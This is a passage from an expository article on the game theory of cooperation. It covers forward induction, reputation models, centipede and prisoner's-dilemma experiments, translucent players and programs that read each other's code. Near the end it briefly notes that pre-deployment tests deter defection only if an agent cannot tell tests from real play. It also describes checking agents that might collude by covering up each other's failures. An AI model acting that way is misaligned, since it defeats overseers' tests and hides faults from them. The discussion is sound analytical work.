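Cooperation can also resume after a defection. Suppose m = 1 again, and Bob defects in round 1 while Ann cooperates. She may believe that if she cooperates in round 2, he will cooperate for the rest of the game unless someone defects again, but that if she retaliates, he will defect in every remaining round. She then does better to forgive him, because she expects to earn 3 in round 2, 3 in round 3 and 5 by defecting in round 4, or 11 in total. If she retaliates, she expects to earn 5, 1 and 1, or 7 in total.

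Bob's defection is also rational if he expected Ann to forgive it. He would then have expected 16 from defecting in round 1 and cooperating until the last round, compared with 14 from cooperating in round 1 as well. Ann actually gets 7 and Bob gets 12, because both defect in round 4.

Cao gives a longer example, a five-round game in which both players also have first-order strong belief. One player defects in round 1 and the other in round 2. Both cooperate in round 3 and then defect in the last two rounds. With the payoffs used here, each would get 10.

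In the rich model, a player can't infer from a defection or an act of forgiveness before the last m rounds whether the other player is rational, since either can be a sensible response to some expectation. Ann still has to decide what Bob expects and how he will respond to her next move, and strong belief does little to help her decide. The theorem therefore sets a limit on cooperation but doesn't imply that any will occur. The 64 sequences for m = 1 include one in which both players always defect, and one in which Ann cooperates three times while Bob always defects, which leaves her with 1 and him with 16.

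Belief in future rationality leads to the same four maximum payoffs. If one player plans to cooperate until someone defects, but to defect in the last k rounds regardless, the other player's best response from any point in the game is the same plan with k + 1 in place of k. So if a player can follow the first plan, a player with one more level of belief in future rationality can follow the second, and two such players cooperate until the last k + 1 rounds. They cannot cooperate for longer, because each level rules out cooperation in one more round, counting from the end. How much cooperation is possible here depends on how many levels the players reason through, not on how they interpret surprises.

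In the efficient-ending game, more levels of reasoning eliminate the worse outcomes. Rationality alone allows (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). First-order strong belief on both sides rules out (1,1), and second-order strong belief leaves only (3,3).

### What happens when some explanations are missing

Strong belief requires Bob to find a rational explanation for Ann's move only if the model contains one. A "sufficiently rich" model contains the explanations he needs. Suppose a rational player with strong belief of some order could make a given sequence of moves in another model, and that model agrees with this one about what is possible at all lower orders. To be sufficiently rich, this model must also include beliefs that would lead such a player to make those moves. A model containing every possible belief is sufficiently rich, but Cao shows that much smaller models can be too.

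The condition excludes models whose set of possible beliefs omits one that would have made a move reasonable. Such models are not necessarily flawed. Cao reports that Battigalli and Friedenberg interpret the set of possible beliefs as a context that the players' history or social conventions may have shaped. They also proved in 2012 that, in any such context, rational players with common strong belief in rationality defect in every round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

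At lower orders, the context can change the result. Missing beliefs can make some cooperative sequences impossible, and they can also let a sophisticated player cooperate later than she otherwise would. In one of Cao's four-round models, Ann has second-order strong belief, and Bob is rational but has no strong belief. In a rich model, Ann would defect from round 2 on. In this one, no possible belief would lead a rational player with first-order strong belief to cooperate in round 1, so when Bob does, Ann concludes that he is rational but less sophisticated than she had thought. She expects him to cooperate in round 3 only if she cooperates in round 2, so she cooperates once and then defects. With the payoffs used here, Ann finishes with 14 and Bob with 4.

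A restricted context can also destroy cooperation in the efficient-ending game. Suppose a history of mistrust has ruled out the possibility that Ann expects Bob to continue at v2. A rational Ann then always stops at v1, so if she continues, Bob cannot explain her move as rational. Strong belief no longer prevents him from suspecting that she will blunder at v3, so he can plan to stop at v2, and both players get 2. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show the same effect in another game and recommend models that contain every possible belief. Belief in future rationality avoids this problem at v2, because Bob can expect Ann to prefer 3 to 0 at v3 without explaining her first move.

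### Which rule serves an agent better?

Reny's game shows when each rule is better. Bob gets 2 by stopping at v2. By continuing, he gets 3 if Ann continues at v3 and 1 if she stops there. He should therefore continue if he thinks she is more likely to continue than to stop.

Suppose that each of Ann's moves goes wrong independently with probability e, which is below one half, and that Bob's moves never go wrong. Before the game, Bob assigns probability q to Ann aiming for 4 and planning to continue at both her vertices. Otherwise, he thinks, she plans to stop at both. By Bayes' rule, he should continue at v2 exactly when q is greater than e. If q is 2%, he should treat her move as planned when e is 1% and as a mistake when e is 5%. It therefore makes sense to look for a plan behind a surprising move when a partner reliably carries out her intentions, and to treat it as a mistake when her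 actions often go wrong for reasons that will not recur.

An agent looking for the plan behind a deviation must also know which plans could make sense to its partner. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2021) illustrates this with a naval battle in Korea in 1597. Admiral Yi Sun-sin faced over 120 Japanese warships with 13 vessels, in a narrow strait where the current periodically reversed. The Japanese could have inferred from his decision to fight that he knew something they did not, but they attacked. When the current turned, their ships collided and the Koreans sank 30 of them.

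Piermont and Zuazo-Garin model players who disagree about which payoffs are possible, or about what the others consider possible, and who never revise these views during play. Even a very small disagreement, found only at high levels of belief about beliefs, can allow outcomes that forward induction excludes. If Ann has a good reason for a move that Bob cannot recognise as rational, he may then expect almost anything from her, and she can take advantage of this. Backward-induction predictions are robust to such small disagreements because they restrict what Bob expects at every point of the game, even where he cannot explain how play got there.

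*Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) limits this criticism of forward induction. It finds that forward induction's predictions are robust to small changes in the players' initial beliefs about payoffs and about each other's beliefs, as long as the players agree on which payoffs are possible. An agent can therefore rely on strong belief when its uncertainty about its partner's beliefs is of this kind, but it has less reason to do so if its partner may have goals that it has never considered.

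Very broad uncertainty about payoffs removes the difference between the rules. If every strategy is the best choice under some possible payoffs, whatever the others do, Bob can explain any move by supposing that Ann has unusual goals. Wang notes that strong belief then excludes no more than common belief in rationality at the start of play does, and Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show the same for backward-induction reasoning. After a surprise in the centipede, Bob may decide that Ann likes to keep the game going, and so continue at v2. In the efficient-ending game, he may decide that she would prefer to stop at v3, and so stop before she can. The outcome (2,2) is then possible in both games under either rule. It improves on the (1,1) that backward induction predicts in the centipede, but leaves each player 1 worse off in the efficient-ending game.

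## Does a small doubt about the other's rationality make cooperation pay?

A player who starts out certain that the other is rational may later see a move that she cannot explain. If she starts with a small doubt instead, she may be able to explain the same move and update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that two rational players will cooperate through most of a long repeated prisoner's dilemma if one of them thinks there is even a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

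### The reputation model

In their version of the game, both players get 1 in a round if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a, which is more than 1, and the other gets b, which is less than 0. (The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used so far correspond to a = 2 and b = −½.) Ann is rational, and she believes with probability δ that Bob can play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise he is rational too.

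Kreps and colleagues look for sequential equilibria, in which every move is the best one given the player's beliefs and the others' strategies, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Play near the end of such an equilibrium is complicated, so instead of describing it in full, they prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. This limit depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. The proof mainly considers a point where n rounds remain and Ann thinks that Bob is the tit-for-tat player with probability q.

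1. If it ever becomes common knowledge that Bob is rational, backward induction applies to the remaining rounds. Both defect, and each gets 0 from then on.
2. If Ann defects in one round, Bob defects in the next. Cooperating there would prove that he is not playing tit-for-tat.
3. Ann can cooperate until Bob defects and then defect for good. This earns her n against tit-for-tat and at worst b against a rational Bob, so she can expect at least qn + b. If she has just defected, she must first put up with a round of Bob's retaliation, and the guarantee is q(n − 1) + 2b.
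4. A rational Bob can imitate tit-for-tat, which never leaves him more than a − b behind Ann. He can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.
5. Suppose Ann has just cooperated. If Bob now defects, he gets at most a, and then 0 for the rest of the game. If he cooperates, he gets at least b now and at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a later. Cooperating is better whenever n is greater than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

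With a = 2 and b = −½, a rational Bob always imitates tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain if q is 10%, or more than 602 if q is 1%. During that time Ann learns nothing from his moves, so q stays equal to δ. In some equilibria she still defects occasionally, but only a limited number of times, because each run of defections lowers her payoff. In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, nobody defects until about that many rounds remain.

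These limits are far from exact. Kreps and colleagues point out that for a = 1.5 and b = −1, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even when Ann is certain that she faces tit-for-tat, although she should then defect only in the last round.

Cooperation can be rational even if Ann herself doesn't doubt Bob's rationality. If Bob is rational and Ann knows it, but he thinks she may not know, he imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her. She acts as if he had succeeded, because she benefits too. The same can happen if Bob knows that Ann knows he is rational, but Ann is not sure that he knows she knows. Kreps and colleagues find that the doubt can be moved up any number of levels in this way. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it is not common knowledge that Bob isn't the tit-for-tat player.

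The effect of Ann's doubt depends heavily on what she suspects Bob of being. A tit-for-tat player's behaviour cannot come from payoffs that he simply adds up round by round, so Kreps and colleagues also consider a more ordinary suspicion, that the other player enjoys mutual cooperation and would rather cooperate than exploit a cooperator. If both players have this suspicion, one equilibrium has them cooperating until the last few rounds. If only one does, both defect throughout. Even when both have it, some equilibria lack long-run cooperation, because a player who enjoys mutual cooperation still wants to defect against someone who will defect, whereas a tit-for-tat player always starts by cooperating.

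### The same mechanism in the centipede

The mechanism from Kreps and colleagues is simple enough to work out in full for the centipede, a game they do not discuss. Suppose that Bob is an agent that always continues with probability p, and is otherwise rational. Ann is rational and does not know which type Bob is, and all of this is common knowledge.

At v4 a rational Bob stops. Let q be the probability Ann assigns at v3 to Bob being the agent that always continues. If she stops, she gets 2. If she continues, she gets 3 against that agent and 1 against a rational Bob, which is 1 + 2q on average. She therefore continues if q is above ½, stops if q is below ½, and is indifferent if q equals ½. At v2 a rational Bob continues only if he thinks Ann is at least as likely to continue at v3 as to stop.

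Now take a p below ½. A rational Bob cannot be certain to stop at v2. If he were, a Bob who continued would have to be the other agent, Ann would continue at v3, and the rational Bob would have done better to continue too. Nor can he be certain to continue, since Ann would then learn nothing from it and would stop at v3, leaving him with 2 instead of 3. So he continues with some probability r in between, and this must bring Ann's belief to exactly ½. By Bayes' rule,

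p / (p + (1 − p)r) = ½, which gives r = p/(1 − p).

Ann for her part continues at v3 half the time, so that Bob expects 3 whether he stops at v2 or continues.

The total probability that Bob will continue at v2 is p + (1 − p)r, or 2p. If he continues, play from v3 onwards is worth 2 to Ann, and if he stops, she gets 0. Continuing at v1 is therefore worth 4p to her. Stopping there is worth 1, so she continues if p is greater than ¼.

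If p is 30%, for example, a rational Bob continues at v2 with probability 3/7. Ann's expected payoff is then 1.2 and a rational Bob's is 3. If Bob proved to Ann that he was rational, each would get only 1. Ann's doubt therefore benefits both players, though most of the gain goes to Bob.

Adding two more moves with the same payoff steps lowers the threshold. The new outcomes are (3,3) if Ann stops at v5, (2,5) if Bob stops at v6, and (4,4) if nobody stops. The calculation for v3 to v6 is the same as the previous one with every payoff raised by 1, so Ann continues at v3 if her belief there is above ¼. If p is below ¼, a rational Bob continues at v2 just often enough to raise her belief to ¼, which makes the total chance that he continues 4p. Continuing at v1 is then worth 8p to Ann, so the threshold is 1/8.

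| Chance p that Bob always continues | Four moves | Six moves |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/8 | Ann stops at v1 | Ann stops at v1 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | Ann stops at v1 | Ann continues at v1, rational Bob sometimes continues at v2 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | Ann continues at v1, rational Bob sometimes continues at v2 | play always reaches v4, where rational Bob sometimes continues |
| above 1/2 | play always reaches v4, where rational Bob stops | play always reaches v6, where rational Bob stops |

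Each further pair of moves halves the threshold. A 1% chance is enough in a game of 14 moves, where the threshold is 1/128.

In this equilibrium, all the players have correct beliefs about how the others play, unlike in Ben-Porath's example, where Bob continues because Ann's first move surprised him. Ann knows that a rational Bob will sometimes imitate the other agent, and she takes this into account, but she cannot tell whether he is doing so this time.

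### A small doubt in the efficient-ending game

In the efficient-ending game, the same sort of doubt allows a worse outcome. Suppose there is a small probability ε that Ann is a faulty agent, which always continues at v1 and then stops at v3. In one equilibrium, a rational Ann stops at v1. Play then reaches v2 only if Ann is faulty, so Bob is certain there that she is, and he stops to get 1 instead of 0. Since Bob would stop, a rational Ann does best to take 2 at v1. This works for any positive ε. Without the faulty agent, Bob's low opinion of Ann at v2 had to be assumed, whereas here it follows from Bayes' rule.

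The cooperative outcome is still possible. If Bob expects a rational Ann to continue at v1, he learns nothing from her first move, and he continues as long as ε is below 2/3. So in this game a small doubt makes cooperation depend on what the players expect of each other, while in the centipede a doubt has no effect unless it is large enough.

### Three other small departures

Limiting the players' memory, like introducing a small doubt about their rationality, is a slight change to the assumptions that can allow cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) models each player as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In the four-round game, a machine needs at least four states to cooperate three times and then defect, because it has to tell the fourth round from the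 others. With only three, it must defect by round 3 if it is going to defect at all against a partner who keeps cooperating. If that partner then defects for good, the machine gets 3 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 12, the same as if it had cooperated throughout. With two states, it can get at most 10 by defecting. Two machines with two or three states each can therefore cooperate in every round. In general, each machine must have fewer states than there are rounds, but at least the two it needs to punish a defection, so the result doesn't cover players who can see the round number.

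Neyman's later paper, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), leaves the players' abilities unchanged but makes them slightly unsure of the number of rounds, T. They always know T to within one round. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly and have about εT levels of mutual knowledge of it, whereas common knowledge would require infinitely many. For a game of 1,000 rounds and an ε of 1%, that is ten levels. An equilibrium close to full cooperation nevertheless exists, perhaps because ten levels are too few for backward induction to reach the early rounds. This uncertainty is a far smaller departure from common knowledge of T than an open-ended game is. If each round were followed by another with a fixed probability, that probability would have to be at least ½ for the threat of permanent defection to sustain cooperation at the payoffs used here.

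Roy Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) assumes that players are content with almost the best payoff available. If Bob cooperates until Ann defects, the most she can gain over full cooperation is 2, by defecting in the last round. That averages 0.5 per round in a four-round game and 0.02 in a 100-round game. If she is willing to give up that much, she has no reason to defect.

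How long cooperation can last depends heavily on when she applies this standard. Suppose she is willing to forgo 0.1 per round but reconsiders in every round, counting only the rounds that are left. In the last round, defecting gains 2, which is too much to give up, so both players defect. Defecting one round earlier then gains 2 spread over two rounds, which is still too much. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the point where 20 rounds remain and the gain is only 0.1 per round, which she is willing to forgo. Cooperation can therefore last until 19 rounds remain.

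*Games With Tolerant Players* gives each player a tolerance t, drawn from a population with differing tolerances, and lets her take only actions whose payoff is within t of her best. In a single prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers her payoff by c and raises the other player's by more than c, she can cooperate exactly when t is at least c. Her beliefs about the other player make no difference, because she loses c by cooperating whatever he does.

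This payoff tolerance is how much Ann herself will give up, whereas Taşdemir's tolerance of errors is how long Bob goes on trusting her. The two can have opposite effects. In the four-move centipede, both players continue throughout if Bob accepts 3 instead of 4 at v4, whereas a tolerance of one error makes Ann stop at v1. In the efficient-ending game, a tolerance of one error guarantees (3,3), but Ann may stop at v1 and take 2 if she is content with 1 less than her best payoff. *Games With Tolerant Players* proves that greater tolerance never removes an equilibrium and can add new ones, though the new ones are not necessarily better.

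### Centipede experiments and the altruist

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) describes an experiment in which students played the game in pairs. The first mover could take 40 cents and leave 10 for the other player, or pass, which doubled both amounts and let the other player choose. According to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article about this work in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, 138 students took part. Some sessions used higher stakes or six moves instead of four, and nobody met the same opponent twice. Only one student took the money at every opportunity, and nine never took it. Students were more likely to take the money with each turn, and later games in a session tended to end sooner.

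McKelvey and Palfrey explained this with a model similar to the one above, in which a small share of players are altruists who pass and the rest know it. Selfish players then pass some of the time early on, and take more often as the pile grows. We can apply the calculation for Ann and Bob to the stakes in their experiment, assuming that only the second mover might be an agent that always passes. A selfish first mover then does better to pass if the probability of such an agent is above 1/49, or about 2%, in the four-move game, and above 1/343 in the six-move game. The nine students who never took the money were 6.5% of the total, so a selfish first mover who had guessed that share correctly would have had good reason to pass.

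The experiment does not show that selfish students reasoned like this, because a student who likes to see the total grow also passes, and so does one who hasn't thought the game through. McKelvey and Palfrey, with Mark Fey, therefore tested a version in which the total stays fixed. The two pots start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. An altruist, a fair-minded player and a selfish one should all take on the first move. According to Engineering & Science, more than half of the games still went beyond the first move, although they all ended early.

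A preference for fairness or for a larger total payoff cannot explain those passes. The three researchers turned to a model in which everyone intends to take the money but sometimes errs, errors that lose more money are rarer, and everyone knows this about everyone else. The model fitted both sets of games. It includes both a player's own mistakes and her response to the mistakes she expects from others. The data do not fully separate the two, and only the second reflects doubt about the opponent's rationality.

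### Asking players what they believe

Yun Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, measured such doubts directly. In Pittsburgh, 120 students played three-move centipede games, half with a growing total payoff and half with a fixed one. Wang chose the payoffs so that, in both versions, a selfish first mover should pass if she thinks the second mover will pass with a probability above 1/3, and a selfish second mover should pass if he thinks the first mover will pass again with a probability above 2/3. Before learning how a game had gone, first movers guessed what the second mover had chosen. Second movers gave a probability for each combination of the first mover's plan and guess, and did so again if they learned that the first mover had passed.

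Students more often chose the most profitable option, given their stated beliefs, when the total payoff was fixed than when it grew. They also expected their opponents to do so more often. With a fixed total, second movers' initial confidence in the first mover rose towards 100% with experience, but it did not rise this way when the total grew. The beliefs needed to justify passing were the same in both versions, so the growing total must account for the difference. But some doubt about the opponent remained even with a fixed total, where a preference for larger totals could not affect choices. Doubt about the opponent and a preference for larger totals therefore both seem to be part of the explanation.

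Wang's measure counts a player as rational only if she maximises her own money. A second mover who thinks the first mover is being deliberately generous therefore counts as doubting her rationality. The fixed-total version is less prone to this problem. Wang also checked for strong belief in rationality and rarely found it in either version. After seeing the first mover pass, few second movers still believed both that she was rational and that she thought they were rational too.

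### Chess players

Researchers can also change a player's beliefs by changing the opponent. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play a six-move centipede game against one another. The first mover could stop immediately, taking $4 and leaving the other player $1. The amounts grew as play continued, and if nobody stopped, the first mover got $256 and the other player $64. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that 69% of first movers stopped immediately. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching exercise that uses their data, reports that 22 of 29 International Masters and all 26 Grandmasters did so, compared with 7.5% of students.

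Stopping at once makes sense only if the first mover is quite confident that the other player would stop next. Passing gets her $2 if he stops and lets her take $16 if he passes, so it pays whenever she thinks the probability that he will pass is above 1/7.

In the laboratory, Palacios-Huerta and Volij also paired students with chess players. Students who played against chess players came close to the backward induction outcome, and reached it about ten times as often as when they played each other. Chess players stopped at the first move less often against students than against other chess players. Facing a chess player changes what students expect of their opponent, but not their skill at backward induction or their taste for fairness. This is therefore the clearest evidence from any of these experiments that beliefs about the opponent's rationality govern when people stop. However, students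 may also feel more generous towards other students than towards chess players.

In *Checkmate* (2009, journal version 2011), Levitt, List and Sadoff repeated the field experiment with the same payoffs at two American tournaments and got almost the opposite result.

| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games between chess players | 211 | 102 |
| First movers who stopped at once | 69% | 3.9% |
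| Grandmasters who stopped at once | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |

The same players also played "race to 100". Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10. Backward induction shows that the second mover can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. Fairness and the opponent's reasoning don't matter in this game, so it tests little besides the ability to reason backwards. A player found the solution at the first possible point in 57% of the games. In a variant with numbers from 1 to 10, where the winning totals are the less obvious 1, 12, 23 and so on, this happened in only 13% of games. Of the fifteen players who made no mistake in either variant, ten were first movers in the centipede, and none of those ten stopped immediately.

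Passing in the centipede game was therefore not a failure to reason backwards. First movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, when they could have taken $4 for certain, and passing raised a player's expected earnings at every decision point except the last. A selfish player with accurate beliefs would therefore have passed early on, as would a generous one, so we cannot tell from the early moves whether players doubted their opponents' rationality or were being generous.

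A player who passes at the last move gives up $64 for certain, and no belief about the other player makes that profitable, so doubt about the other's rationality can't explain it. Of the players who reached that move, 37% passed, including both of the perfect reasoners who got that far. One Grandmaster explained his choice by saying of his unseen opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue." He added that he would have stopped against an enemy who might use the money to hurt him. At least some of the passing in this sample therefore came from preferences about who gets the money. When such preferences are common, a selfish player also has a sound reason to pass earlier in the game.

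It is still unclear why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Levitt and colleagues kept each pair together for all three games, but the players did not know beforehand that there would be more than one game, and those who began with the centipede game stopped immediately even less often (1.9%). They mention that tournament players often agree to a draw in advance or arrange to split the prize money, so their subjects may have been used to cooperating with opponents. In each group, most first movers did what would earn them the most if the others in the group behaved as expected. So the results conflict over what chess players expect from one another, which a chess title evidently doesn't determine.

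### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model by varying whether subjects could build a reputation with their opponent and how likely it seemed that the opponent was irrational or altruistic. The subjects' responses strongly supported the model. Because Andreoni and Miller manipulated the belief that an opponent might be irrational or altruistic, instead of inferring it from play, this is good evidence that the belief affects cooperation. The experiment does not distinguish irrational opponents from altruistic ones, but the model does not require this distinction, only an opponent who reliably returns cooperation.

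Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked subjects in eight-round games to state, in every round, the probability that the other player would cooperate. Subjects' estimates were generally accurate, and they anticipated the decline in cooperation towards the end. But they were too optimistic about the late rounds, tended to overestimate how many others used their own strategy, and underestimated how many used less cooperative ones. Their strategies were mostly best or nearly best replies to their beliefs.

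In the reputation model a rational player's beliefs about others' strategies are correct, and she cooperates because she can exploit or imitate a committed type. The subjects in this experiment look more like the players in Cao's constructions, each expecting to defect slightly before the other. Given their beliefs, most of what they did can be explained without a taste for fairness. It is unclear why they expected so much late cooperation, because Aoyagi and colleagues asked only about the opponent's actions, not the reasons behind them.

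Such optimism fades with experience, but slowly. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) analyzes earlier experiments and reports a new one. How much people cooperate at first depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds, contrary to backward induction. An important reason is that these change how confident a player must be in the other for cooperation to be worth trying. With the payoffs used here and four rounds, a player who cooperates until the other defects can expect to do better than one who always defects if she thinks the probability of meeting someone like herself is above 1/5. With eight rounds, the threshold falls to 1/13.

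Over many games, subjects settle on cooperating up to a certain round and defecting afterwards, and that round moves earlier as they gain experience. For the payoffs that Aoyagi and colleagues later reused, Embrey and colleagues found that the last cooperative round of an eight-round game came one round earlier for every ten games played. If that pace held, cooperation that initially lasted through round 7 would disappear after about 70 games. This pattern fits both selfish players who learn when others defect and fair-minded players who cooperate only while they expect cooperation in return.

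## What changes if the others can detect an agent's change of plan?

In the models described so far, Ann takes Bob's strategy as fixed when she considers changing her own. He may respond to her moves, but his plan for responding stays the same. This makes sense if nobody can see her plan until she acts on it. But if Ann is a software agent, Bob might be able to read her code or a log of her reasoning, question her beforehand, or run a copy of her. He may then learn of her change of plan before he chooses, and change his own plan too.

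Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players "translucent" if a change of plan by one may lead the others to change theirs, and "opaque" if it cannot. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a firm a small reward r, and being sued costs it a much larger penalty p. Suing is better by r whatever the other firm does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε. If a firm believes the other would sue in response to a leak, planning to sue earns it r but adds an expected penalty of εp. With a reward of 2, a penalty of 100 and a 3% chance of a leak, a firm that plans to sue gains 2 but loses 3 on average, so neither firm sues.

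### Rationality among translucent players

Halpern and Pass model this with a function f(ω, i, t), which gives the state closest to ω in which player i follows strategy t. It resembles Halpern's selection function, but it starts from a change of strategy instead of a vertex, and the other players' strategies and beliefs may change as well. If Ann follows strategy s and gives each state ω′ the probability P(ω′), she is rational if, for every alternative t,

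Σ P(ω′) h(s, s_B(ω′)) ≥ Σ P(ω′) h(t, s_B(f(ω′, Ann, t))).

Here h is Ann's payoff and s_B is Bob's strategy in the given state. The left side is what she expects from keeping her plan, and the right side is what she expects from switching to t, including Bob's reaction.

Ann counterfactually believes a proposition if she is certain that it would hold whatever strategy she switched to. Common counterfactual belief of rationality means that every player is rational, counterfactually believes that the others are rational, counterfactually believes that the others hold this belief too, and so on. Ann need not believe that she would still be rational after switching, since the new strategy might be a bad one.

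Halpern and Pass prove that this condition permits exactly the strategies that survive repeated removal of minimax-dominated ones. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of some other strategy. The test is demanding because the model does not restrict what Ann may believe about Bob's reaction. She can expect his most favourable response if she keeps a strategy and his least favourable one if she switches, so a strategy is irrational only if even these beliefs cannot justify it.

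In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, neither choice is minimax dominated:

| Ann's choice | Worst payoff | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 0 | 3 |
| defect | 1 | 5 |

Defecting guarantees Ann a payoff of only 1, while cooperating can bring her 3. Suppose that whenever she cooperates, she is certain that Bob is cooperating too and would defect if she did, so she expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Suppose also that whenever she defects, she is certain that he is defecting and would still defect if she cooperated, so she expects 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. If Bob's beliefs mirror hers, both players are rational whatever moves they make, and they have common counterfactual belief of rationality. This holds even when one cooperates and the other defects, although each is then wrong about the other. If one player changing strategy never affected the other's strategy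 or beliefs, the same condition would allow only defection.

Repeatedly removing choices sometimes leaves only one. Halpern and Pass describe a game in which two players each name a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and a player who names the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 gives a player at most 1, while any other number gives at least 1.5, so the procedure removes 1. It then removes 2, and so on until only k is left.

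The procedure removes no strategies in the four-move centipede, so play can end at any of the five end points. In the efficient-ending game, it removes only Ann's plan to continue at v1 and stop at v3, and play can still end with (1,1), (2,2) or (3,3). Translucency therefore makes cooperation possible in the centipede but does not guarantee it in the efficient-ending game.

### How likely must detection be?

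*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) derives a condition for cooperation from specific beliefs about detection. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger amount, b. Ann intends to cooperate and thinks Bob will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she decided to defect instead, he would notice with probability α and defect too.

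If Ann cooperates, she pays c and receives b with probability β, so she expects βb − c. If she defects, she pays nothing, but Bob now cooperates only if he was going to and does not notice her change of plan. She therefore expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good when

βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, which simplifies to αβb ≥ c.

The left side of the simplified condition is the help Ann expects to lose through detection, and the right side is the cost she would save by defecting. Capraro and Halpern (2016) give the condition as a strict inequality in the conference version of *Translucent Players*, but by their own definition of a best response, cooperating is still rational when the two sides are equal.

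Suppose that b is 5, c is 1 and β is 80%. If α is 30%, Ann expects 3 from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting, so she cooperates. If α is 20%, she expects 3.2 from defecting, so she defects. The threshold for α is 25%, and it rises to 50% if β is 40%, because there is less cooperation to lose.

The same reasoning applies to the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, although they do not fit this pattern of costs and benefits. Ann gets 3β if she cooperates and 1 + 4(1 − α)β if she defects. Even if she is sure that Bob intends to cooperate (β = 1), the chance of detection, α, must be at least one half for cooperating to do as well as defecting. If β is below one third, defecting is better even when detection is certain.

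More agents can make detection a stronger deterrent. Capraro and Halpern also study a game where each player can put a dollar into a common pool, and every dollar returns ρ dollars to each player. With ρ at 0.5, α at 10% and β at 80%, contributing pays only if there are at least 14 players, since every additional player might notice a defection and withhold a dollar. Additional players have the opposite effect when firms compete on price, because a single firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole market.

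### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One of his programs, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they get 3 each. If one of them submits a different program instead, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) reports Tennenholtz's general result that such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her.

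CliqueBot compares programs' text, not their behaviour, so two programs that work in exactly the same way will both defect if one developer adds a comment or renames a variable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more robust program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DupocBot looks for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so nobody can exploit it.

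Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" meets this condition because DupocBot cooperates once it finds a proof.

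A program can also run the other program instead of proving something about it. The ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. Two of these bots simulate each other until one cooperates outright, which takes ten runs on average if ε is 10%, and then every program in the chain cooperates. A program that always defects would get only 1.4 on average against this bot, instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the bot also cooperates with programs that rely on proofs, so developers do not have to choose the same method. The approach works less well with more players. With three, each program would have to simulate two others, and the simulations might never finish if ε is below one half.

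Agents usually know only part of what determines each other's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. In their terms, a player has "undetectable deviations" if she can always switch to a program that makes any move she likes but looks the same to the other player. If both players can do this, only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game remain, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. Testing an agent beforehand therefore deters defection only if the agent cannot tell the tests from the real interaction. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain.

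They also prove that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium at any level of transparency. Two agents that ignore each other's code can therefore still end up with (2,2) in the efficient-ending game. Cooperation between agents is also not always good for others. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that are supposed to check each other's work and might cooperate by covering up each other's failures.

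### Language models as readers of code

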